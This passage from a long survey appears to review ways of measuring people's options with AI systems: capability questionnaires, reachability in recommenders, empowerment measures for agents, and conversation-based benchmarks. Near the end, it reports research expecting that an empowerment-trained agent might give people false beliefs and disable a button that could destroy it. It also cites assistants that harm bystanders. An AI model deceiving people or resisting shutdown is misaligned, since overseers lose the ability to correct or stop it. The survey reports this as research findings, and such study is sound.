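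An index for a letting site could record whether each renter can afford a home, apply for it, get into the building and travel to work from it. Counting only the homes that pass all four checks would be better than averaging the checks, because a renter cannot use a home that fails even one. Fayard and colleagues' method could then score those homes on several dimensions of welfare.

### Asking people what they could do

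Researchers can also ask people about their capabilities directly. Anand, Santos and Smith argue in *The measurement of capabilities* that capabilities can be measured. They show that household surveys already contain some capability questions, and that researchers can write similar ones for many areas of life.

ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for evaluating health and social care, has five questions, which cover stability, attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Each question has four levels of answer, worded with phrases such as "I am able to" and "I can have" (*Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*).

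Al-Janabi and colleagues asked 34 people in the UK to think aloud while they completed a capability questionnaire. Six of the 170 answers contained an error, and people struggled with another ten. Together these made up 9% of answers, compared with 7% for a standard health questionnaire, so the capability questions were only slightly harder. Several people clearly separated what they could do from what they did. One woman said she could have plenty of love and friendship, and later explained that she was "a bit picky and choosy" about company.

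Others had trouble with the word "can". One man wondered whether it meant that he was worthy of love, then answered according to how much love he had. People also disagreed about whether family commitments limited their independence or were something they had chosen. Al-Janabi and colleagues recommend telling people more clearly which constraints and what time period to consider. This matters for a letting site too, because a renter may be unable to move to a house now but able to next year, after passing a driving test.

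Answers also vary when people repeat the questionnaire. *The ICECAP-A instrument for capabilities* reports reliability of 0.72 in a UK sample and 0.86 in a Danish one, where 1 means perfect agreement between the two rounds. Individual questions were less reliable than those on the health questionnaire. A small change in someone's score after they start using an assistant could therefore easily be noise.

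### Applying the approach to AI systems

We have not found a study that gave ICECAP-A or another standard capability questionnaire to users of an AI system, although one may exist. The protocol for *E-HEalth treatment in Long-term Dialysis (E-HELD)* includes ICECAP-A in a trial of internet-based therapy, but doesn't describe the therapy as AI.

The closest study is by Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Twelve people each researched one question about reproductive health using a specialist chatbot, ChatGPT and Google, and assessed each tool against capabilities from Nussbaum's list. The same feature could help one person and hinder another. ChatGPT's confident tone led some participants to accept its answers without checking, while a more sceptical participant wanted to check the sources it cited. Advice to see a doctor reassured one participant, but another said she would ignore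 it and try another site if the problem was urgent.

Zhong and colleagues report themes and quotations rather than scores. Some of what they classify as a loss of capability, such as frustration with a repetitive chatbot, is closer to a functioning because it describes how people felt rather than what they were free to do. The participants were highly educated and used GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model.

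In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) test the advice instead of asking users. They wrote 400 messages from the point of view of people whose circumstances rule out some obvious options, but the messages don't state the obstacle outright. In one, a PhD student in the US can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, so advice to apply for an emergency visa is no use to her. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the 15 models tested, scored all the responses from 1 to 5. Every model scored lower, by an average of 24%, on whether the person could act on the advice than on whether it had understood the situation.

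That percentage is hard to interpret because a point for understanding may not be worth the same as a point for usable advice. The scores for usable advice are more helpful for comparing models. GPT-5.5 scored 2.75, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.17. But no model averaged above 3.1 for the safety of its advice, so a high score for usable advice doesn't guarantee that the advice is safe to follow.

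A study of a letting assistant could combine these methods by randomly assigning renters to the assistant or the search page and then asking them about individual homes: "Could you have moved into this home next month if you had wanted to, and what would have stopped you?" This question is much more specific than ICECAP-A's questions about achievement or enjoyment, and seeing a list of flats would probably not change people's answers to those much. Researchers should check a sample of renters' answers about the homes against rents, bus times and landlords' decisions, because renters may not know that a landlord would refuse them.

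### Deciding which capabilities count

*The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* explains that Nussbaum prefers one universal list of capabilities, whereas Sen thinks people should draw up lists for particular contexts. A fixed list makes it harder for a company to leave out a capability its product damages, and it allows comparisons between products. But it may omit what matters locally, and Ratti and Graves note that Nussbaum doesn't make clear what minimum level people should have. An open list can include the concerns of the people affected, although whoever runs the process may influence which concerns it includes.

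London and Heidari's model offers a sensible compromise. It uses a common list to set the minimum and adds each person's own goals above it. For a letting site, the common list could include safety and access to work, and renters could add goals such as living near relatives. Evaluators should decide what goes on the common list, and what counts as one option, before they see any results.

A more basic objection is that the approach is too vague to apply. Ratti and Graves acknowledge that it could seem to replace one set of abstract principles with another that has "a much heavier theoretical background". They reply that conversion factors make it practical. An evaluator can start with the benefit a tool promises, identify the capability it is supposed to expand, and check what users would need to get that benefit. This works well for finding obstacles such as a missing bus route, but it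 doesn't determine how much weight to give a gain in one capability against a loss in another.

*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) proposes that governments settle such questions through discussion. It distinguishes freedom as capability (conditions within a person or organisation) from freedom as opportunity (the options and constraints around them). Policymakers, affected people, independent experts and developers would discuss both, using the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as a starting list. They would judge whether a system enables or constrains each kind of freedom, and record their arguments and disagreements.

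Separating capability from opportunity could help a government decide whether to offer training or build a bus route, but the distinction is hard to apply consistently. Fourie puts infrastructure under opportunity but housing, food and water under capability, although these also depend heavily on external conditions. In Sen's usage, a capability already requires both the ability to act and suitable circumstances. Fourie also deliberately avoids scores, and responds to the criticism of vagueness by offering a procedure instead. A government could use the framework to decide whether to regulate letting assistants, but it would need a count of usable homes, or a similar measure, to check whether a new version of an assistant had reduced the number of places where renters without cars could live.

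## Testing what a user can reach by steering a recommender

Renters can often change what a site shows next by saving, hiding or rating homes, or by typing a request. A count of the usable homes on a results page doesn't measure this. Suppose two sites show a renter the same ten studios. Hiding a few studios brings up shared houses on the first site, but the second keeps showing studios whatever the renter does. Both sites get the same score for the first page, although only the first site gives the renter a way to find a shared house.

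Researchers define reachability as the highest probability a user can give themselves of seeing an item, using the actions the system allows. The first version measured only whether the user could get the item at all.

### Recourse and availability

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, say that a user can reach an item if some permitted change to their ratings would make the system recommend it. To find the easiest such change, they solve this problem:

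minimise cost(r; rᵤ) over all r in M(rᵤ), subject to i being in π(r)

Here rᵤ is the user's current ratings, M(rᵤ) contains every set of ratings they could change to, and π(r) is the list the system recommends given ratings r. The cost measures how far the new ratings are from the old ones, or from the ratings the system expected the user to give. The user can't reach item i if no permitted ratings put it on the list.

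A user's recourse is the share of unseen items they can reach. A renter who could get a site to recommend 150 of the 200 homes they haven't seen has 75% recourse. An item is available if at least one user can reach it, so a home can be available even if a particular renter can't reach it.

### Why some items never come first

Matrix factorisation represents each user and each item with a short list of numbers, called a vector. It predicts how much a user will like an item by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose a letting site describes each home by location and space, and recommends only the home with the highest predicted score.

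| Home | Location, space | Score if only location matters | Score if location counts for 70% | Score if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio in the centre | 4, 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| House at the edge of town | 0, 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Flat halfway out | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The flat's numbers are exactly halfway between those of the other two homes, so its score is always the average of theirs. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so the flat can tie for first place but never win outright. Plenty of renters would prefer a compromise to either extreme, but the model can't represent that preference.

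Dean and colleagues prove in general that if every item is plotted as a point, only the items at the corners of the convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points) can come first. Any other item is a weighted average of the corners, so at least one corner always scores as high or higher. Some models also give each item a fixed bonus, and a large enough bonus can bring an item inside the hull to the top.

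Showing more items helps make each one reachable. If the site recommends two homes, the flat appears for every renter who doesn't weigh location and space exactly equally. But then no renter can see the studio and the house together. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) extends the corner condition to whole lists by adding up the vectors of the items on each possible list. The studio and the house add up to (4, 4), halfway between the totals for the other two pairs, (6, 2) and (2, 6), so that pair can't rank first either. An evaluator who checks items one at a time could therefore find every item reachable and still miss that no user can see certain items together.

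Many newer search tools also rank documents by multiplying vectors. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, show how many numbers each vector needs if some query must be able to return every possible list of k documents from a collection of n:

(number of possible lists) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

Here d is the length of the vectors, and every returned document must outscore every document left out by at least 2γ. Each list needs its own query, and the queries must be far enough apart to produce that gap, so a space with few dimensions can't fit a query for every list. With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, lists of 100 need vectors of at least 425 numbers, and lists of 1,000 need at least 3,296. Web-scale search usually uses vectors of fewer than 1,000 numbers. Nobody wants most of these lists, so the bound alone doesn't show that users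 lose anything they would want. But Weller and colleagues also found that leading models failed on very simple questions, such as who likes apples, when the test included every combination of relevant documents.

### How many films users could reach

Dean and colleagues tested matrix factorisation on MovieLens 10M, a public dataset of about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. When the model represented each film as a vector of 16 numbers, only about 60% of the films passed their availability test for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% passed, even when the system recommended very few films at a time. The films that failed had fewer ratings and lower average ratings. The test checks only one possible user for each film, the one whose vector matches the film's, so some of the films that failed may be available.

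To reach every available film, a user may need to control as many sufficiently different ratings as there are numbers in the model's vectors. In a sample of 100 users, small models gave more recourse to users with short histories, while large models gave more to users with long histories. When users could react only to five new films, random films gave slightly more recourse than the five the system expected them to like best. These were early results on a fairly simple type of recommender, and the recourse tests covered only the 1,000 most-rated films.

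### From yes or no to a probability

Many recommenders include some randomness, so a user's actions change the chance of seeing an item instead of settling the matter. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore define reachability as a maximum:

ρ\*(u, i) = the highest value of P(the system recommends i to u after action a), over all permitted actions a

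Two more measures show how much difference the user makes. Lift is the highest probability of an item being recommended that the user can bring about, divided by the probability if the user does nothing special. Rank gain is the number of places the item moves up the system's ranking.

Suppose a renter has three permitted actions, and the item is a room in a shared house.

| Action | Steps | Chance that the site recommends the room next | Chance relative to doing nothing |
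|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the profile alone | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Save one shared house | 1 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Change the ratings of six homes | 6 | 0.60 | 12 |

The room's reachability is 0.60 and its lift is 12. If it was eighth in the ranking and the third action puts it first, the rank gain is seven. Judged from a single recommendation, the room would have seemed almost absent.

The maximum chance of seeing the room depends only on what the interface permits and how the recommender responds, so a company could calculate it before releasing a new version, without a model of human behaviour. To work out the average chance, an evaluator would also need to know how often renters take each action. If 90% do nothing, 9% save a shared house and 1% change six ratings, the average is 0.069.

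A real system may allow far too many combinations of ratings to try one by one. Curmei and colleagues study systems that turn scores into probabilities with a rule called softmax:

P(i) = e^(βsᵢ) ÷ (e^(βs₁) + … + e^(βsₙ))

Here sᵢ is the item's score, and a higher β makes the choice less random. The logarithm of this probability is βsᵢ minus a log-sum, the quantity economists use to value a set of options. If each score changes linearly with the user's ratings, finding the best ratings is a convex problem, so a search can't get stuck at a maximum that isn't the highest one, and standard software can solve it efficiently.

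They tested this on MovieLens 1M (6,040 users and 3,706 films), a sample of listening data from the music site LastFM, and clicks on 247 categories of Microsoft news. For the films, they measured the correlation between a film's average rating and its average chance of being recommended across users. A correlation of 1 would mean that better-rated films always had a higher chance.

| Recommender | Correlation if users do nothing special | Correlation if users take the best action for each film |
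|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours, which scores an item from the user's ratings of similar items | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Users of the nearest-neighbour system could do almost nothing to offset its bias toward highly rated films, so the designers would have to change the system itself. With matrix factorisation, users could in principle offset much of this bias.

Curmei and colleagues prove that adding one number to each vector can make every item reachable without changing any current prediction, so reachability need not reduce accuracy. In the letting example, the flat would get 2.83 as its third number, and the studio, the house and every renter would get 0. Existing scores would stay the same, but a renter whose later ratings gave them a large third number would see the flat first. The proof assumes that users can change enough suitably different ratings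 and give each one any value, whereas real scales usually stop at five stars.

### Several rounds, and other people's influence

Sharma and colleagues extend the measure to several rounds of recommendations. Future reachability covers what a user could get recommended by reacting to the next few recommendations. Past reachability covers what they would see now if they had rated earlier recommendations differently. If someone sees only cat videos but would have got a wider mix by rating some of them badly, the narrow feed is partly a result of their own ratings. If new ratings can't widen the feed, the user has little control over it, whatever the cause.

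Other users also affect what a person sees. A landlord might use fake accounts to rate homes and push a rival's flat off a renter's page. Sharma and colleagues measure this influence as instability, the largest change one user can make to the probabilities of another user's recommendations.

The paper concludes that randomness involves a trade-off, because it increases users' reach but also lets other users influence them more. Its experiments on MovieLens 1M support only the second claim, and its introduction states the opposite on both points. Making the system less random reduced instability on average but raised lift. Some lifts were around 1,000 at β = 5, the less random setting, while at β = 0.8 most were barely above 1 and the highest were around 10.

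The trade-off makes more sense if reach means the highest probability instead of lift. Curmei and colleagues found that more randomness raised the average highest probability but lowered lift. Randomness gives unlikely items a better chance, but the user doesn't control which of them appear. If each recommendation independently has a 5% chance of being the room, a renter who loads ten has a 40% chance of seeing it without changing their profile. Lift can mislead too, since raising a chance from 0.001% to 1% is a lift of 1,000 but leaves the item unlikely to appear. Evaluators should report lift together with the starting and highest probabilities.

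Other comparisons show a clearer tension between reach and stability. Over five rounds instead of one, a user could reach more, but other users could also change more of what that user saw. Matrix factorisation gave users more reach and less stability than a recurrent neural network, which takes the order of past ratings into account.

Sharma and colleagues also show that an outsider can estimate these measures without seeing the system's code, by changing ratings slightly and observing how the recommendations respond. For reachability, the actions they found this way were less effective than those found with full access, so an outside audit may underestimate what users can reach.

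### Tests on newer recommenders

No published study appears to have measured reachability on a major platform's live recommender. The closest recent work concerns generative recommenders, which give each item a short code and recommend items by writing out their codes one symbol at a time. To save time, they use beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of promising partial codes at each step. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (2026) explains that once the search drops a partial code, it can no longer recommend the user any item whose code starts that way.

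*Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items* (2026) measured these losses on a dataset of beauty products. In each of 22,363 cases, the researchers hid a product the user later chose and checked whether the search kept it. With 50 beginnings kept at each step, the search lost about 50% of the hidden products at the first symbol and another 37% at the second. Most of these losses probably came from poor predictions rather than the shortcut, because the search kept 89% of the products that the model would have ranked in its top ten. The search recovered some of the rest, with no extra computation, when it kept more beginnings at the first step and fewer at later steps.

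These tests hold the user's history fixed, so they show what the system drops but not whether the user could get it back. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) adds that a high success rate for hidden items doesn't mean the system covers the catalogue. A reachability test would have to change the user's history or requests and run the search again.

*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a recommender that accepts written requests can be steered. It paired MovieLens users and measured how closely one user's top ten films could come to resemble the other's. Genre and decade filters alone closed most of the gap when the two lists were very different. Adding up to three rounds of written requests cut the remaining gap by 30% to 45%. But a language model wrote the requests, and it could see the target list, which real users can't.

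### Paths that no real user would find

The main objection to reachability is that an item hardly counts as an option if reaching it takes a sequence of actions nobody would think of. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that their maximum assumes perfectly strategic users who know how the model works internally. Dean and colleagues warn that the analysis "may lend an appearance of fairness without substance" if its assumptions about how hard actions are for users don't match how people behave. For example, a rental site could claim that every home was reachable while most renters saw only studios.

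The objection applies much more to high scores than to low ones, because if even a perfect strategist can't reach a home, ordinary renters can't either. Reachability is therefore better evidence that a system closes off options than that it keeps them open.

A high score is more informative when the test limits the user's effort. In the example, a renter who takes at most one step has a reachability of 0.20 instead of 0.60. An evaluator can also measure how many steps the renter needs for a chance of at least 50%, which here is six. Reporting the results for zero, one and six steps is better than choosing a single limit, because a company could pick the limit that suits it.

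The kind of action a user must take matters as well as the number of actions. Reaching the room might require a renter to give one star to homes they like, and an option is a poor one if people can get it only by misstating their tastes. Dean and colleagues' cost measure partly accounts for this, since it rises as ratings depart from those the user has given or would be expected to give. A stricter test would allow only honest ratings.

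Even a short, honest path is of little use if people don't know about it. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use existing controls, which often don't work when used. Better controls may help. When 19 users of the film site Letterboxd tried the written requests, they rated their ability to express what they wanted at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for filters alone. They had already watched 5% of the recommended films, compared with 15%. The participants were mostly keen film fans who had eight minutes to try each version, so ordinary users might benefit less from written requests.

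### Follow-up prompts

With a language model, the permitted actions are follow-up prompts, and the outcome is whether an option appears in the next answer. A first answer can omit options the model would readily mention later. For example, missing brands appeared once shoppers' requests included the right cues. An evaluator could record how often an option appears after zero, one and two follow-ups.

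*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model can produce from what people can get it to produce. In the study, 277 people saw images from ten image generators and had five attempts to recreate each one with the generator that had made it. Raters were dissatisfied with 60% of the results. The fifth attempt was closer to the original than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A language model that rewrote people's first prompts without seeing the target improved the images about half as much as they did, so much of their progress may have come just from trying again.

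A smaller study with news headlines and five language models gave similar results, and raters were very satisfied only 17% of the time. Participants couldn't use words from the target unless the original headline also contained them, which made the task harder than most real requests. The models are also old, and current ones may well be easier to steer. But participants could see exactly what they were trying to get, which gave them a large advantage over a renter.

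An evaluator should report prompts that name an option separately from general follow-ups, because only users who have already thought of the option can name it. Suppose an assistant mentions shared houses in 5% of its first answers, in 20% of its answers to "What else is there?" and in 60% of its answers to "Could I share with other people?" For renters who haven't thought of sharing, the reachability is 0.20. People who haven't seen the list of missing options should write the general follow-ups, so that the prompts don't hint at those options.

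Assistants could also offer directions for users to choose from. When Vafa and colleagues let people pick from suggested variations of an image instead of rewriting their prompts, the share of people whose last image was better than their first rose from 55% to 74%. A rental assistant could end its answer by offering to show shared houses or homes further out, which would help renters who didn't know what to ask for.

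Taking the best of many prompts also exaggerates reachability when each estimate is noisy. Suppose ten follow-ups each have a true 20% chance of bringing up shared houses, and the evaluator tries each one seven times. There is about an 80% chance that at least one of them will succeed three or more times, which would put estimated reachability at 43% or higher instead of 20%. To avoid this, the evaluator can pick the best prompt with one set of runs and measure its success rate with a fresh set.

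## Measuring how an acting agent changes a person's later options

Reachability measures what a user can get a system to show. An agent that books, buys or files things also changes what its user can do later. If a rental agent pays a non-refundable deposit on one flat, the results page may still show every other home, but the renter may no longer have the money to rent any of them. To detect this loss, an evaluator has to ask what the renter could still achieve afterwards.

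### Empowerment

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. It is the channel capacity between someone's actions and the states that follow. In communication theory, channel capacity is the most information a line can carry. Here the person's choice of action is the signal, and the later state is what arrives at the other end. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula:

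E(s) = the highest value of I(A; S′ | s), over all ways of choosing actions in situation s

A is the action and S′ is the later state. I is their mutual information, or how much the action reveals about the state:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high if many different states could follow. Subtracting the second removes the variety due to chance rather than to the person's action.

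If chance plays no part, the second term is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can bring about. Suppose a renter has four possible actions: take a studio, a suburban flat, a room in a shared house, or nothing.

| What the agent does first | Where the renter's four actions lead | Distinct states | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the three listings and waits | Studio, flat, room, no home | 4 | 2 bits |
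| Lets the deadline for the room pass | Studio, flat, no home, no home | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Spends the renter's savings on a non-refundable deposit for the flat | No home, flat, no home, no home | 2 | 1 bit |
| Signs a lease on the flat | Flat, flat, flat, flat | 1 | 0 bits |

Because these scores are logarithms of a count, the objections to counting options apply to them too. But unlike a count, empowerment also depends on reliability. If the renter can ask for either of two homes and the agent always books the right one, the renter has 1 bit of empowerment. If the agent books the wrong one 10% of the time, the renter has 0.53 bits.

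The measure can also cover a sequence of actions. Suppose a renter applies for one of two homes today and can withdraw next week. There are three possible outcomes (the first home, the second, or neither), which give 1.58 bits. If the agent makes the application binding, only two outcomes remain, which give 1 bit. An evaluator who looked only at today's choice would see no difference.

### Effective empowerment

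Finding the most informative way of choosing actions is difficult when there are many actions and the effects take time. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the way the person and the agent actually behave. They add it up over time, giving less weight to later moments:

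effective empowerment = the expected sum of γᵗ × I(person's action at time t; a later state | state at time t)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Researchers can estimate this quantity from records of behaviour, but it depends on the person's habits. If the agent has let the deadline for the room pass and the renter picks each of the four actions equally often, the mutual information is 1.5 bits instead of 1.58. If the renter always takes the flat, the mutual information is zero, no matter how many homes are available.

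This is a serious weakness in a measure of options. A renter with settled tastes would score zero both before and after an agent removed every home except the one they prefer. Judging an intermediary by the resulting choice has the same problem. The original version avoids it because empowerment depends on what the person could do and what would follow, not on what they tend to do.

Most of this research trains assistants to increase a person's empowerment, meaning their influence over what happens next. Such an assistant doesn't need to guess what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used a simpler substitute for empowerment and tested it on people remotely controlling a simulated vehicle or machine. Myers and colleagues tested their version in grids with obstacles and in the cooking game Overcooked.

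They also prove that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on how well people achieve their goals on average, if a person can eventually reach every state and their possible goals are spread evenly over all the states. The best defence of counting options rests on a similar assumption about tastes. Renters' goals are not spread evenly, since hardly anyone wants to end up with no home and no deposit.

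In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant. They trained it to complete text that a language model could easily predict and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than a model without this training whose suggestions were capped in length. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%).

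A rental agent could follow the same rule by filling in forms and stopping before it picks a home. But a predictable decision can still be important. If a renter is 95% likely to take the flat, the decision carries only 0.29 bits of information, so an agent that used only this measure to decide when to stop might sign the lease itself. The renter may then be unable to cancel the lease, whereas a programmer can delete a bad suggestion. Ellis and colleagues measured whether people liked and accepted the suggestions, but not what they could do afterwards.

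A high empowerment score is good for the user only if it measures the user's own influence. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures the agent's influence, which could rise while the user's falls.

### When helping one person limits another

An agent can also reduce the options of people it doesn't serve. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. They measure the harm to a bystander as the bystander's effective empowerment with a baseline assistant minus their effective empowerment with the trained one.

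Their experiments use five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that block the way. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever they succeed. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The baseline assistant acted at random. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

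| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. The training goal mattered a lot once the assistant could move any box, and most when it could also freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant helping with an inferred goal freezes the bystander because it treats their movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so there is less reason to freeze them.

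The rates depend heavily on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left the box where it was. This counts as a loss because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. If the baseline were no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing. The definition also counts a loss of any size, so an assistant with no real effect could appear harmful in many layouts by chance. Chance can't plausibly explain a rate of 96%, but it might explain much of the rates near 50%.

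The published algorithm is also narrower than the definition. It fixes the bystander's first move, has everyone else move at random, and records where the bystander is after three steps. The score therefore reflects the positions the trained assistant creates, but not how it would respond to the bystander's next move. An assistant that would block every move could look less harmful than it is.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. This method requires someone to decide how much weight each person gets. It also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which would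 be difficult for an agent competing with thousands of strangers for the same flats.

### Long-term human power

Mutual information takes no account of what people might want to achieve or of the mistakes they make in trying. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that includes both, and they develop it further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They treat a goal as any set of states a person might want to reach. For each goal, they estimate the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a reduction for delay. They then combine the probabilities:

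power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

Here C₁ is the probability of achieving the first goal, and so on. Every possible goal has the same weight, whereas Arrow's measure weights each preference by how likely it is. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals the person can reliably achieve. A renter who is certain to get either of two homes they choose has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. A renter with a 50% chance of getting whichever of four homes they try for has log₂(4 × 0.25), or 0 bits. When outcomes are certain, the measure is again the logarithm of a count.

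The probabilities come from a model of how people behave. In the 2025 paper, people act partly from habit and partly by imperfect calculation, and they have beliefs about what others will do. They also expect the agent to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for realism. Under this assumption, an agent can increase a renter's power by promising never to sign a lease without asking, because the renter can then plan around the promise.

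Long menus can reduce power in this model because people are more likely to pick the wrong item. At a moderate level of accuracy (β = 2), someone choosing from six options picks the one they want 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With 20 options, they succeed 28% of the time and have 0.65 bits, about the same as with two options. The best menu length follows from the assumed error rate, so the model is not evidence that real people suffer from choice overload.

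The 2026 paper also calculates how often an agent should ask for confirmation. If people give the wrong instruction 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%, asking once raises the discounted chance of the right result from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly. An agent that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, because that measure doesn't account for human error.

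To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to those with less:

combined power = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … )

I₁ is the first person's power, and a higher ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. The 2025 paper sets ξ to 1 so that no gain to one other person can justify taking away someone's last choice between two options. But this protection is weak in a larger group. Suppose three renters can each choose between two homes. Leaving one renter with a single home would raise the combined score if the other two could then each choose from more than four. Preventing this when 1,000 other people gain would require a ξ of about 10.

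The measure can also reward unwelcome behaviour if developers use it as a training goal. Heitzig and Potham expect that an agent trained this way might give people false beliefs about one another when this helps those people reach more goals, and that it would usually disable a button that could destroy it. These are reasons for caution about training agents on the measure, but an evaluator can still use it to compare existing agents.

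### Measures based on conversations

Other researchers judge what assistants write instead of modelling future states. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six kinds of behaviour with 500 simulated messages each. OpenAI's o3 model scored each reply by starting from ten points and deducting for specific faults. The averages below are for 25 models.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
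|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information the model needs | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes a false claim in a paragraph of facts | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
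| Encourage learning | Asks for help in working out an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Newer models didn't always do better. On social boundaries, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 90%, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. On clarifying questions, though, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, all since superseded, scored between 62% and 81%, while 12 older models scored below 10%. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, o3's ratings agreed moderately well with their average rating (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual raters agreed less with the other raters (0.32).

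The tests for clarifying questions and important decisions are the most relevant to an acting agent, since both concern who makes the decision. But each test is a single message and reply, and the model takes no action. An assistant could get full marks for leaving the decision to the renter even if it mentioned only one flat.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for the risk that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or hand over actions that should reflect their own values. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the risk in the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check, over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic.

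The risk of false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe cases of the other two risks were rarer. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user's regret at sending a message the assistant had written. They found false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since many people would never return to tell the assistant about the harm.

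Users were more likely than usual to rate a conversation positively when it carried a moderate or severe risk, which is another reason not to rely on satisfaction. Ratings were lower than usual when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them had noticed.

None of these rates measures how many options people had. The study defines people as empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values within its constraints, so even a prisoner can be empowered. An agent that left a renter only one flat to choose from would not disempower them in this sense if it described the situation accurately and the renter chose sensibly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues leave the narrowing of available actions to future work, along with harm users do to others through AI.

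### Moving beyond small simulated worlds

Yang and colleagues have tested their measure of harm to bystanders only in grids of 25 squares. Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 measure in one small grid, where an assistant learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way in all five training runs. Their 2026 paper has proofs and worked examples but no experiments. Myers and colleagues tested their training method on slightly harder tasks, but only in grids and a video game. Ellis and colleagues involved real programmers, but they used a rough substitute for empowerment to choose the training text and didn't calculate anyone's empowerment afterwards.

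These measures compare what would follow from different actions in the same situation. A real renter can take only one of those actions, which is one reason to use simulated worlds. An evaluator could get closer to real use with a resettable copy of a booking site. They would let the agent act, save the resulting state, and then try each of the renter's possible next steps from there. The state would consist of homes, deposits, deadlines and cancellation terms. The evaluator could score the possible endings by quality as well as by number.

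The result would depend on how long the renter waits before acting, so the evaluator should report it for more than one waiting period. Suppose the agent spends the renter's savings on a deposit for the suburban flat, which the landlord will refund if the renter cancels within seven days. If the other homes stay available, the renter still has 2 bits on the first day, because they can cancel and take any of them. On the eighth day the renter has 1 bit, even if the agent has done nothing since.

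## Experiments and audits of filtering on online platforms

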